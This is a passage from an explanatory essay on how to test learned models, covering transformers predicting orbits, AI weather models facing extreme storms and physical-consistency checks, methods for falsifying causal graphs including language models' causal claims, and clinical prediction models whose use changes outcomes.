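Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the original transformer a separate token for each bin. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins were no more related than those for distant ones. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had only partly learned which bins were next to each other. It represented a circular orbit as four fuzzy clouds. A network needs a good map of positions to compute distances, and it needs distances to compute gravity. Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

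This created a new problem, because small errors grew from step to step until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. The researchers fixed it by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the transformer learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs.

The model now predicted orbits well, but by Kepler's method. The last change was to limit its input to the two most recent positions instead of 100. In Newtonian mechanics, two positions a short time apart are enough, because they determine both where a planet is and how fast it is moving.

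Liu and colleagues tested for each kind of knowledge by trying to estimate quantities from a weighted sum of the activations. The table gives the share of variation in each quantity that the best weighted sum explained.

| Positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

So the failure that Vafa and colleagues found belongs to a particular training set-up and not to transformers as such. But the result is weaker than a discovery of Newton's law. If $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$ and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, then

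$$\frac{\vec F_t}{m} \approx \frac{\vec r_{t+1} - 2\vec r_t + \vec r_{t-1}}{(\Delta t)^2}$$

A transformer that sees only $\vec r_t$ and $\vec r_{t-1}$ and predicts $\vec r_{t+1}$ accurately almost has to compute something close to the force. All the planets in this experiment orbited the same sun, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues read the force from activations but did not repeat the fine-tuning test, which would have shown whether the transformer uses force when it learns something new.

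The version given 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, since fitting a whole ellipse averages out noise. A developer choosing by accuracy would therefore have picked the version without Newton's forces. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a network that computes forces could handle situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this. A simple test would be to predict a planet's path after a collision. A network that computes forces needs only two positions recorded after the impact to work out the new orbit, but one that fits a single ellipse to the last 100 positions would make errors while some of those positions were from before the impact.

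### Four experiments on an artificial atmosphere

Weather models allow the same kind of test. Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and similar networks take in the state of the whole atmosphere, predict its state some hours later, and use that prediction as the next input. They learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the weather since 1940 that combines observations with a physics-based model. The purely learned networks have no built-in equations of motion.

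Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested whether Pangu-Weather had nevertheless picked up the physics. They started it from the average weather of a season, which is smoother than any real day in its training data, and corrected its output at each step so that this average stayed constant. Then they disturbed the artificial atmosphere in four ways whose effects meteorologists know from theory and observation:

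- They warmed the air over part of the tropics by 0.1 degrees a day. The expected wind pattern formed near the heating, and waves spread into higher latitudes over the next 20 days.
- They added a trough of low pressure high above the western North Pacific. In winter conditions it produced storms that developed and moved east as real ones do, and in summer conditions it produced much weaker ones.
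- They created an area of low pressure at one height and left the air still. Within an hour air began to flow towards the low, and over six hours the wind turned until it blew around it, about as fast as the Earth's rotation would make it turn.
- They placed a weak low-pressure system over the tropical Atlantic. It grew into a hurricane only if its pressure started more than about 5 hectopascals below normal. When they removed all the water vapour from the air, a system that had grown rapidly died away instead.

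These tests were fairly severe. Hakim and Masanam had expected any local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in the training prevented this. A network that had only memorised weather patterns might well have behaved that way. But they chose the experiments themselves and judged the results mostly by whether they looked right. They did not run a physics-based model on the same disturbances, so they could not measure the size of the errors.

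### Storms stronger than any in training

A real disaster may be more extreme than those in the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) simulated this situation in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained versions of the weather model FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For some versions, they first removed every moment at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which excluded roughly all hurricanes and typhoons of Categories 3 to 5. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the highest category.

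The versions trained without strong storms forecast ordinary weather, weaker storms and the paths of strong storms about as well as the others, but they could not forecast a storm's growth to Category 5. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 85 miles an hour in a day. Nearly all of the 255 forecasts from the full version, and nearly all of those from the control, predicted that Lee's central pressure would fall below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5. Every forecast from the version without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken at first and then slowly recover, with its pressure staying above 980 hectopascals, and nothing in the output indicated that the forecast was wrong.

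The training data still contained many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help, probably because different processes drive them. Versions trained without strong storms from the western Pacific, but with strong tropical storms from the Atlantic, did forecast intensification in all the Pacific storms in the test. For three of the 13 storms, they did about as well as the full version.

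This result is consistent with Hakim and Masanam's experiment, which simulated hurricanes in an artificial atmosphere. Pangu-Weather's training data included many strong hurricanes, but the setting was new. A network may reproduce a familiar process in a new setting and still fail to predict it at a new strength. Sun and colleagues tested only one design, though they expect the result to apply to others that learn in the same way. Sudden changes in a storm's direction can also be a problem. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted storm tracks better overall than physics-based models between 2020 and 2024, but did worse on rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun.

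### Checks on physical consistency

Another test is whether forecasts obey the laws of physics. For example, air cannot appear from nowhere, and wind, pressure and temperature have to be consistent with one another. Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026) collected nine such tests in *PhysMetrics.Weather* and applied them to ten-day forecasts for every day of 2020. The table gives the results of three tests on day ten. HRES is a leading physics-based model, and NeuralGCM combines a solver for the physical equations with neural networks.

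| Measure | HRES | NeuralGCM | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift in total water vapour (% a day) | −0.10 | 0.02 | −0.27 | 0.18 | no data |
| Finest detail kept (km) | 112 | 315 | 505 | 1,127 | 3,128 |
| Excess mismatch of wind and pressure (m/s) | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 28.8 |

The ideal value for both the drift and the mismatch is zero. The models with values of 112 and 315 kilometres lost no detail, because those are the finest scales they could have shown. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather produced blurrier forecasts at longer lead times because they were trained to minimise average error, which is lower for a smooth compromise than for a sharp storm in slightly the wrong place. FuXi's value of 3,128 kilometres indicates that it lost energy at larger scales, but it had too much energy at the finest scales, and the excess may be artificial noise.

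Blurring can even make a forecast look more physically realistic. Real air is never perfectly balanced, yet on a check of vertical balance the learned models came closer to perfect balance than ERA5 did. Kasteleyn and colleagues therefore scored each model by how far its imbalance was from ERA5's, rather than from zero.

A storm forecast can have low average error and still be physically inconsistent. In *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*, Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026) studied how Bris, a learned model with a fine grid over northern Europe, forecast Poly, a storm that struck the Netherlands in July 2023. Bris's average error was relatively low, but fine-scale noise in its output disrupted several of the balances that hold in the atmosphere.

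However, a failed check does not always show which model forecasts worse. Sun and colleagues examined two versions of FourCastNet, one that forecast Category 5 storms fairly well and one that missed them. They found that in both versions, the winds near the centre of strong storms did not balance the pressure as they should.

### Why passing every check is not enough

In *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026) argue that passing a check is inconclusive too. They distinguish physical consistency (satisfying chosen physical requirements) from dynamical fidelity (changing over time as the real system does). Every valid check rules out some wrong models, but testers can apply only some of the possible checks, and the models that pass may still be far from the truth.

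Their example is a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring. Let $q$ be its position and $p$ its momentum, in units that make the spring's equations as simple as possible:

$$\dot q = p, \qquad \dot p = -q$$

The dots stand for rates of change. If the weight starts at $q=1$ and $p=0$, the point $(q,p)$ travels round a circle and returns to its start after time $2\pi$. The energy, $\tfrac12(q^2+p^2)$, never changes.

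A model that multiplies both rates by 1.1 still moves its point around the same circle, so it conserves energy and has every symmetry of the original. But it runs 10% too fast, so after five bounces of the real weight, the model has completed five and a half and predicts that the weight is at the opposite end of its path.

Another model might add a little friction, so that $\dot q = p - 0.1q$ and $\dot p = -q - 0.1p$. Its timing is exactly right, but it loses about 72% of its energy in one bounce. A check on energy detects the error in this model but not in the fast one, while a check on timing does the reverse.

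Lassen and colleagues therefore recommend testing how a process unfolds as well as what it conserves. Experts choose the physical quantities, and the researchers search past data for those that help predict what happens next. They then hold the relations they found fixed and test whether a model's forecasts reproduce them.

They applied this to the Northern Annular Mode, an index of the large-scale air circulation around the Arctic, which they measured in the lower stratosphere. They took 772 dates from the winters between 1979 and 2025 when the index was close to neutral. They then searched the preceding days and weeks for conditions, such as unusual wave activity or winds, that separated the dates after which the index rose from those after which it fell. After discarding patterns that could easily be due to chance, they kept 672 relations.

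Three learned models then made forecasts from the same dates. The table gives their average errors six to ten days ahead. The index columns show how far the forecasts' mean and variance under each condition were from ERA5's.

| Model | Mean of index | Variance of index | Temperature (degrees) | West–east wind (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 0.17 | 0.20 | 2.29 | 5.73 |
| FengWu | 0.15 | 0.21 | 1.76 | 4.49 |
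| Pangu-Weather | 0.09 | 0.11 | 2.17 | 5.49 |

FengWu had the lowest errors in temperature and wind, but Pangu-Weather reproduced the relations best. FengWu was closest to ERA5 on the index for the first three days but furthest from it by the tenth. It also had the largest error under conditions that preceded a strong fall in the index, at 0.33, compared with 0.27 for GraphCast and 0.15 for Pangu-Weather.

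The relations are predictive and may not be causal, and ERA5 is partly a model. Some of the conditions summarise up to 30 days of earlier weather, which the forecasting models were not given, so a mismatch may reflect missing information rather than wrong dynamics. Most of the winters fall within Pangu-Weather's training period, 1979 to 2017, so many of the dates are not new cases for that model. The comparison still shows that ranking models by forecast error can give a different order from ranking them by how well they reproduce a particular process.

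### Excellent forecasts from imperfect physics

Despite these faults, learned models have become some of the best weather forecasters in the world. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest that one of the faults, the lack of a butterfly effect, may even help. In the real atmosphere, this effect makes tiny disturbances grow extremely fast and spread from small scales to large ones. The team also trained a network to run backwards, from today's weather to yesterday's. Its output stayed useful 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for a forecasting version. This should be practically impossible, because physical equations break down when run backwards, as friction in reverse makes small errors grow explosively.

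Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both oddities to training data that leave out small, fast motions. A network can learn the average effect of these motions on the large-scale weather without inheriting the errors they cause. As evidence, they ran four official versions of Pangu-Weather that predict 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours ahead at each step. With shorter steps, disturbances grew more realistically but the forecasts got worse. The 1-hour version was useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. Some of that loss may come from applying the network 24 times for each day of the forecast, which gives its errors more chances to build up.

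Forecasts of tropical storms are especially good. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared learned models with the main physics-based system of the European weather centre ECMWF, running each many times per storm to get a spread of possible outcomes. For about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, Google DeepMind's FGN gave a higher probability than the physics-based system to the places where the storm went. The study included only storms that formed, so it could not count false alarms.

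FGN also passed a test of a derived prediction. In real storms, stronger winds go with lower central pressure. FGN's training scored each variable at each location separately, so it never directly rewarded matching wind to pressure correctly. Yet the rank correlation between peak wind and lowest pressure was −0.83 in FGN's storms and −0.88 in the weather centre's analyses. FGN therefore captured the relation even though it got the size of both quantities wrong, with peak winds too weak for much of the forecast period.

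Another learned model, GenCast, predicted positions better than the physics-based system for 78% of the same storms, but its peak winds were too weak by about as much as FGN's. Both learned models were more accurate than the physics-based system on storm position but less accurate on peak winds.

The 2025 results are strong evidence about the paths of future storms, which depend largely on background winds that are not rare, as Sun and colleagues point out. They are weaker evidence about a storm more intense than any in the training data, because a season contains few such storms, if any. According to Chalumeau and colleagues, another study from 2026 found that physics-based models were still better at forecasting record-breaking weather. Developers could learn more by repeating Sun and colleagues' experiment on the models now in use, but they would have to retrain each one without the strongest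 storms in its training data.

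## Testing the causal relations a model posits

A model can forecast well even if it reverses cause and effect. In a hurricane, for example, low pressure and strong winds occur together, so each helps to predict the other regardless of which causes which. If a learned model implies that some quantities cause others, those causal claims imply that certain patterns should appear in observational data. Such data can therefore refute some of the claims without an experiment, even if nobody can name all the quantities involved.

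### Causal graphs and the independences they imply

A causal graph has a node for each quantity and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. In the tomato grower's model, the graph is heating → $Z$ → harvest.

The rule that connects such graphs to data is the Markov condition. As Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, explain, it makes each quantity independent of everything it does not affect, once we know the values of its direct causes. For three quantities $A$, $B$ and $C$, the arrows can produce these patterns:

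- In a chain, $A \to B \to C$, the quantities $A$ and $C$ are normally correlated, but they are independent among cases with the same $B$.
- With a common cause, $A \leftarrow B \to C$, the pattern is the same as in a chain.
- In a collider, $A \to B \leftarrow C$, the quantities $A$ and $C$ are independent, but they normally become correlated among cases with the same $B$. If heating and fertiliser both increase the harvest, for example, a heavy crop without fertiliser suggests strong heating.

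In the greenhouse, the Markov condition requires the harvest to be independent of the heating, given $Z$. The grower can calculate $Z$ from the heating records and pick out the weeks when it was 10. In some of those weeks $Z$ had fallen from 12 with the heating at 8 kilowatts, and in others it had risen from 8 with the heating at 12 kilowatts. The harvest should average 70 kilograms in both groups. If it averaged 75 in the weeks with stronger heating, the graph would be wrong. The heating might also affect the harvest by a route that bypasses $Z$, or something else, such as sunshine, might influence both the heating and the harvest.

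### Spearman's test for a hidden cause

Often nobody has values for the hidden quantity. The psychologist Charles Spearman faced this problem in 1904, when he argued that a single factor, general intelligence, influenced pupils' marks in Classics, French, English and mathematics. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the tetrad test, which is still in use, to this work.

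Suppose a model posits one hidden cause, $L$, of four measures of a tomato plant: height, stem thickness, leaf area and fruit weight. If we scale every quantity to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a linear model for measure $i$ is

$$X_i = \lambda_i L + \varepsilon_i$$

The loading $\lambda_i$ is the correlation between the measure and the hidden cause. The remainder $\varepsilon_i$ is uncorrelated with $L$ and with the other remainders, so two measures are correlated only through $L$. Their correlation is $r_{ij} = \lambda_i\lambda_j$. With loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the correlation between height and stem thickness is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$.

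There are three ways to divide four measures into two pairs. Multiplying the correlations of the two pairs gives the same result each time, because every product contains each loading once:

| Pairs | Correlations | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Height and stem, leaf and fruit | 0.72 × 0.42 | 0.3024 |
| Height and leaf, stem and fruit | 0.63 × 0.48 | 0.3024 |
| Height and fruit, stem and leaf | 0.54 × 0.56 | 0.3024 |

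The products would be equal whether $L$ was soil temperature, root disease or something with no name. Different loadings would change the products' value but not their equality. The four measures connect the graph to the world, so we can run the test without knowing what $L$ represents.

Suppose some plants stand in the shade of others, and shade makes them both taller and thinner-stemmed. This lowers the correlation between height and stem thickness to 0.60, so the first product falls to 0.252 while the others stay at 0.3024. If the difference is too large to be due to chance, the data refute the model's combined assumptions of one hidden cause, straight-line effects and no other links among the measures.

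The failure does not show which of these assumptions is false. Ying and colleagues give an example in which one hidden cause drives all four measures, but two of them also depend on its square. If every coefficient is 1 and the cause has a standard normal distribution, the products, calculated from covariances instead of correlations, are 3, 1 and 1. One product differs from the other two, as with the shaded plants, although there is no extra link. Ying and colleagues developed a test that allows for curved effects. It transforms two of the measures so that, on average, the hidden cause affects them as it affects a third, and then checks whether all three have the same average at each value of the fourth. Applied to four tests of spatial ability, it supported a single common factor.

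The tetrad test also needs a lot of data. With 26 plants, a true correlation of 0.42 could easily be measured as anything from about 0.04 to 0.70.

Several other graphs would also pass the test. All six correlations would be the same if height influenced $L$ instead of $L$ influencing height. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012) notes that the products are also equal when one hidden cause influences three measures and another influences the fourth, however the two causes are related. For example, if fruit weight had a loading of 0.9 on a second hidden cause, and that cause had a correlation of two thirds with $L$, fruit weight would have the same correlations with the other measures as if it had a loading of 0.6 on $L$.

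The test can rule out a graph in which two hidden causes each drive two measures. If height and stem thickness depended on one cause, leaf area and fruit weight depended on another, and the two causes had a correlation of 0.5, the products would be 0.3024, 0.0756 and 0.0756.

Equal products do not even guarantee that a single hidden cause is possible. According to *Star graphs induce tetrad correlations* (2013), Heywood proved in 1931 that a single hidden cause also requires, in general, that the correlation between any two measures not be negative when a third is held fixed. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) describes an interpretation in which the hidden variable is a summary and not a cause. Skill at addition, for instance, could be a person's total score on all possible addition problems.

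### How many violations are too many?

A large graph can imply thousands of independences, and software can test each of them on data. Even a correct graph will usually fail some tests, because they give false alarms and the data may reflect causes that nobody measured. Eulig and colleagues examined three real datasets for which experts largely agree on the causal graph or engineers can infer it from the system's design. The data contradicted 8% of the implied independences for proteins in immune cells, 22% for a cloud computing system and 50% for the specifications of cars. A tester who allowed only for the nominal 5% false alarm rate would have rejected all three graphs.

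Eulig and colleagues therefore compare a graph with shuffled versions of itself. They leave the arrows where they are, move the variables' names around at random and count the violations again. Each shuffled graph makes as many claims as the original, and claims of the same complexity. If $V(G)$ is the number of violations for graph $G$, and $\sigma(G)$ is a random shuffle, the test calculates

$$p = P\big(V(\sigma(G)) \le V(G)\big)$$

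If more than 5% of the shuffled graphs do at least as well as the original, the researchers count the original as falsified. The three accepted graphs passed, with $p = 0.03$ for the protein graph and $p$ close to zero for the other two. The researchers also simulated experts who knew the links among some of the variables and guessed the rest. On all three datasets, the experts' graphs failed on average when the experts knew the links among 80% of the variables or fewer.

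Some graphs imply too little for this test to be informative. To detect them, Eulig and colleagues measure how many shuffled versions imply the same independences as the original. The greenhouse graph implies only that heating and harvest are independent given $Z$. Its three names can be ordered in six ways, and the two orders that keep $Z$ in the middle imply the same independence. That is a third of the orders, far more than 5%, so the test cannot refute the graph.

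A graph that passes this test fits better than most of its shuffled versions, but some of its arrows may still be wrong. Passing is weaker evidence when an algorithm learned the graph from the same data. Many algorithms build a graph to match the independences they find, so only independences that the algorithm did not use, and that do not follow from those it used, can support the graph. Choosing informative extra tests can be difficult. *On Different Notions of Redundancy in Conditional-Independence-Based Discovery of Graphical Models* (2025) describes a case in which only one extra test would reveal the error, and one of the paper's own selection methods does not select that test.

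A single unusual event can sometimes provide stronger evidence. Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026), in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, use the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. Suppose the boiler fails and the harvest drops to a level that normally occurs once in 10,000 weeks. A rival graph has sunshine as the only cause of the harvest, and sunshine that week was no more unusual than in half of all weeks. If the rival were right, the chance of such an extreme harvest would typically be at most

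$$\frac{1/10{,}000}{1/2} = \frac{1}{5{,}000}$$

One week would therefore be strong evidence against it. The tester must know where the disturbance started, or at least the maximum number of quantities it hit directly. This simple version of the test also assumes that the true graph has at most one route between any two quantities, ignoring the direction of the arrows.

### Graphs learned from different sets of variables

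Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Compatibility*, test the algorithm that produces causal graphs by running it on different subsets of the variables and checking whether the resulting graphs could all come from one joint model. They argue that causal results should be stable across subsets of variables. This extends a common statistical check, that a result is stable across subsets of the data points.

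The main example uses the PC algorithm, which infers arrows from independences. It assumes faithfulness, meaning that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. In a greenhouse version of the example, cold weather directly reduces the harvest, but it also makes the grower turn up the heating, which increases the harvest by the same amount. The weather and the harvest are then uncorrelated, although the weather affects the harvest by two routes, so faithfulness fails. The grower also applies fertiliser, independently of the weather and the heating.

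Given data on heating, harvest and fertiliser, the algorithm finds that heating and fertiliser are independent and that both are associated with the harvest. This pattern indicates a collider, so it infers heating → harvest ← fertiliser. When weather replaces fertiliser, the algorithm finds that weather and harvest are independent and that both are associated with heating, so it infers harvest → heating ← weather, which reverses the arrow between heating and harvest.

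The two graphs also disagree about what would happen if someone set the heating. Write $x$ for the heating and $y$ for the harvest. The graphs imply, respectively,

$$p(y \mid do(x)) = p(y \mid x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(y \mid do(x)) = p(y)$$

Both could be true only if heating and harvest were independent, and they are not. More data would not remove the contradiction, because the weather and the harvest really are uncorrelated.

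Faller and colleagues define two notions of compatibility:

- Graphs are interventionally compatible if some joint causal model fits the observed data and agrees with every effect of an intervention that the graphs allow someone to calculate.
- Graphs are graphically compatible if one larger graph reduces to each of them when we hide the variables it leaves out. Hiding $Z$, for example, reduces heating → $Z$ → harvest to heating → harvest. Hiding a common cause leaves a double-headed arrow between its effects.

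Real algorithms often fail these tests, so the researchers also measure the degree of failure. For interventional compatibility, the incompatibility score is roughly the share of pairs of variables on which the graphs conflict, among the pairs for which at least one graph commits to an effect that someone could estimate. The graphical score compares the graph $G$, learned from all the variables, with the graphs $G_1, \dots, G_k$, learned from $k$ subsets:

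$$\kappa = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d\big(G|_{S_i},\, G_i\big)$$

Here $G|_{S_i}$ is what remains of $G$ after hiding everything outside subset $S_i$, and $d$ counts the links that differ.

Faller and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with known causal graphs to test whether the interventional score tracks real mistakes. They used RCD, an algorithm that allows for hidden causes, under conditions that met its assumptions. Many of the graphs it learned from subsets were still incompatible. The score correlated at 0.52 with the number of wrong links in the full graph, after adjustment for how densely connected the true graph was. Using the score to choose between two settings of the algorithm, they picked the better or an equally good one for 72% of the datasets. The score is therefore useful for comparing algorithms, but it leaves most of the variation in error unexplained.

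*How PC-based Methods Err* (2025) also finds that its coherency score, which is calculated without ground truth, is related to the learned graph's distance from the true graph. Under many violations of the algorithm's assumptions, the score levels off at a lower value no matter how large the sample is. This could help testers tell a false assumption from a shortage of data.

Faller and colleagues stress that compatibility is necessary but not sufficient for a correct result. For example, a hypothetical algorithm sorts the variables by how random they are, draws an arrow from each variable to every later one, and adds a hidden common cause for every pair. Its graphs are always compatible, because the order never changes and the hidden causes make it impossible to calculate any effect on which the graphs could disagree.

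When graphs are incompatible, the test does not show which one is wrong. The graph learned from all the variables may even be the true one, while a graph learned from a subset is wrong. Faller and colleagues argue that nobody should trust an algorithm that produces incompatible graphs, since either its assumptions are false or it had too little data. They offer no threshold for an acceptable score. Orchard and colleagues point out that the method is not a valid statistical test as it stands, unlike the comparison with shuffled graphs.

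### Causal claims made by language models

Researchers have begun to apply these tests to language models, which often make causal claims about questions that nobody can settle by experiment. One test checks whether a model reasons correctly from a given causal graph. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) described two independent causes of one effect to more than 20 language models and asked for probabilities. Learning about one cause should not change the probability of the other when nothing is known about the effect. Most models treated the causes as independent, but the 48 students in an earlier experiment with the same tasks did not. Because the graph was given, the result does not show whether a graph that a model proposes is true.

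Jahn and Janzing (2026), in *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility*, tested causal claims produced by language models. They gave ten models the correlations between seven country-level variables, such as literacy, income and happiness. Each model put the variables in causal order and estimated the total effect of each one on every later one.

Any such list of linear effects fits exactly one joint model, so outright contradiction is impossible. But the joint model may be implausible. Suppose literacy, income and happiness all have correlations of 0.5 with one another, and a language model answers that literacy affects income, that both affect happiness, and that each total effect is 0.5. Each answer perfectly explains the correlation for its own pair. Together they run into trouble:

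1. Literacy affects happiness partly through income, which accounts for $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ of its total effect. The other 0.25 must be direct.
2. Because literacy raises both income and happiness, it adds $0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.125$ to the correlation between them.
3. With income's own effect of 0.5, that correlation should be 0.625, but it is 0.5.
4. An unknown influence must therefore contribute exactly −0.125.

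Adding variables to a model should normally leave less correlation for unknown influences to explain. Jahn and Janzing's compatibility score sums the squares of the unexplained parts of the correlations when each pair is considered alone, then subtracts the squares of those left in the joint model. A negative score, such as the example's $0 - 0.125^2 \approx -0.016$, is evidence that some of the claims are wrong. The researchers proved that the score is positive on average for true claims, under fairly general assumptions about how causal models arise.

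Many of the ten language models received negative scores, while effects chosen at random scored above zero on average. More capable models tended to score higher. Some of the negative scores may have arisen because models copied each correlation from the prompt as their estimate of the effect. Copying leaves nothing unexplained in any pair, so a model that did this throughout could never score above zero.

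The researchers also asked the models whether each pair had a causal effect, in which direction, and whether something else explained most of the correlation. They then counted how many answers would have to change for all of them to fit one graph. For example, if literacy affects income and income affects happiness, literacy must affect happiness. Only one set of answers needed no changes, and it contained every possible link, much like the graphs of the imaginary algorithm that always passes. The check also assumes that effects do not cancel out the way the weather's two effects on the harvest did. Jahn and Janzing describe passing as a sanity check and recommend also judging how informative the claims are.

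*IV Co-Scientist* (Sheth, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea of compatibility to instruments. An instrument is a quantity that influences a cause and affects the outcome only through that cause, which lets researchers estimate the cause's effect even when hidden factors influence both the cause and the outcome. In a linear model, two valid instruments for the same question should give similar estimates. The researchers had language models propose instruments for five questions, such as how sanitation affects mortality, and tested whether the resulting estimates agreed more closely than those from 2,000 random pairs of variables. The estimates from GPT-4o's instruments differed by about half as much as those from random pairs, but the agreement was statistically significant at the 5% level for only two of the five questions.

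Even significant agreement would be limited evidence that the instruments were valid. Two instruments that both reflect a country's wealth could give similar wrong estimates because they share a bias. Random variables may also be only weakly related to the cause. Their estimates would then be erratic, and even invalid instruments could easily agree more closely than they do.

Other systems use failed tests to improve a graph. In *DMCD* (2026), a language model drafts a causal graph, statistical software checks the implied independences against data, and the language model revises the graph where the data contradict them. This may correct mistakes, but if the revised graph passes the same tests, that isn't independent evidence that it is right.

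## Testing the interventions a model recommends

Tests on past records can refute a causal graph, but they rarely establish what will happen when someone acts on a model's advice. The tomato grower's records show the harvests observed when the heating was at 12 kilowatts, $p(y \mid x)$. To decide whether to turn the heating up to 12, the grower needs to know what harvest that change would produce, $p(y \mid do(x))$. Where the two differ, a model that forecasts accurately can still give bad advice, and more records of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

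### Why pneumonia patients with asthma looked safe

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s research project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. The researchers scored their models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset, the best neural network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, scored 0.77.

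Another program in the project learned readable rules, and one was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help faster.

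Suppose, using invented figures, that pneumonia kills 5% of asthma patients in intensive care, 25% of those who stay at home, and 11% of patients overall. A model trained on the hospital's records predicts a 5% risk of death for an asthma patient, which matches the records. If the hospital then sends this patient home as "low-risk", the patient's risk rises from 5% to 25%.

If every asthma patient in the records received intensive care, testing the model on held-out records cannot reveal the 25%. The dangerous model would even score better on those records than one corrected to rate asthma as a danger, because the asthma patients in them mostly survived. The slides for Caruana (2022), *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describe the uncorrected model as good for health insurers, who need to know what happens to patients under the usual care. The model needs to be corrected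 before anyone uses it to choose the care.

The project dropped the neural networks and used logistic regression. The regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but changing one weight fixed it. The researchers could have repaired the networks as well, but they worried that the networks might have learned other such patterns that nobody had noticed. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on data from the project, it again rated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason.

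A tester could have found the asthma pattern without reading the model, although people often cite this case as an argument for models they can read. The tester could have entered the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without. The records had 46 features, so trying each of them this way is quick. Doctors knew that the model's answer is wrong for a patient at home, which neither reading nor testing the model shows.

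### Predictions that make themselves true

When people act on a model's predictions, they change the outcomes against which those predictions are later checked. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model used this way can harm patients and still look accurate.

In one example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best predicted survival. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but radiotherapy works better on fast-growing ones.

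Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast tumours. Of those with slow tumours, 60 survive whether or not they receive radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumours, 40 survive with radiotherapy and 20 without it.

| | Survivors, slow tumours | Survivors, fast tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model: everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow tumours treated | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

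Because this model makes only two different predictions, its AUC is the average of two shares: the survivors who had slow tumours, and the patients who died who had fast ones. Before the change these are 60 out of 100 and 60 out of 100. Afterwards they are 60 out of 80 and 80 out of 120, so

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{60}{80} + \tfrac{80}{120}\right) \approx 0.71$$

Twenty more patients have died, and the model separates survivors from the rest better than before.

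The theorem covers models that use one yes-or-no feature, in places that previously treated everyone or no one. If the treatment never reduces anyone's chance of survival, and the new policy reserves it for patients with a good predicted outcome, the AUC cannot fall, however good or bad the model was initially. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

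A helpful model can look worse after people start using it. Suppose 30 of 100 high-risk people and 10 of 100 low-risk people would have heart attacks, and doctors give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. There are now 15 fewer heart attacks, but the AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are closer. A hospital that watched only the AUC might withdraw the model.

Calibration gives a better warning. The cancer model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast tumours, but only 20% of them now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A loss of calibration can therefore mean that using the model did harm or that it did good. The warning also disappears if developers retrain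 the model on the new records, because it will then predict 20% survival for patients with fast tumours, doctors will keep withholding the treatment, and survival will stay at 20%.

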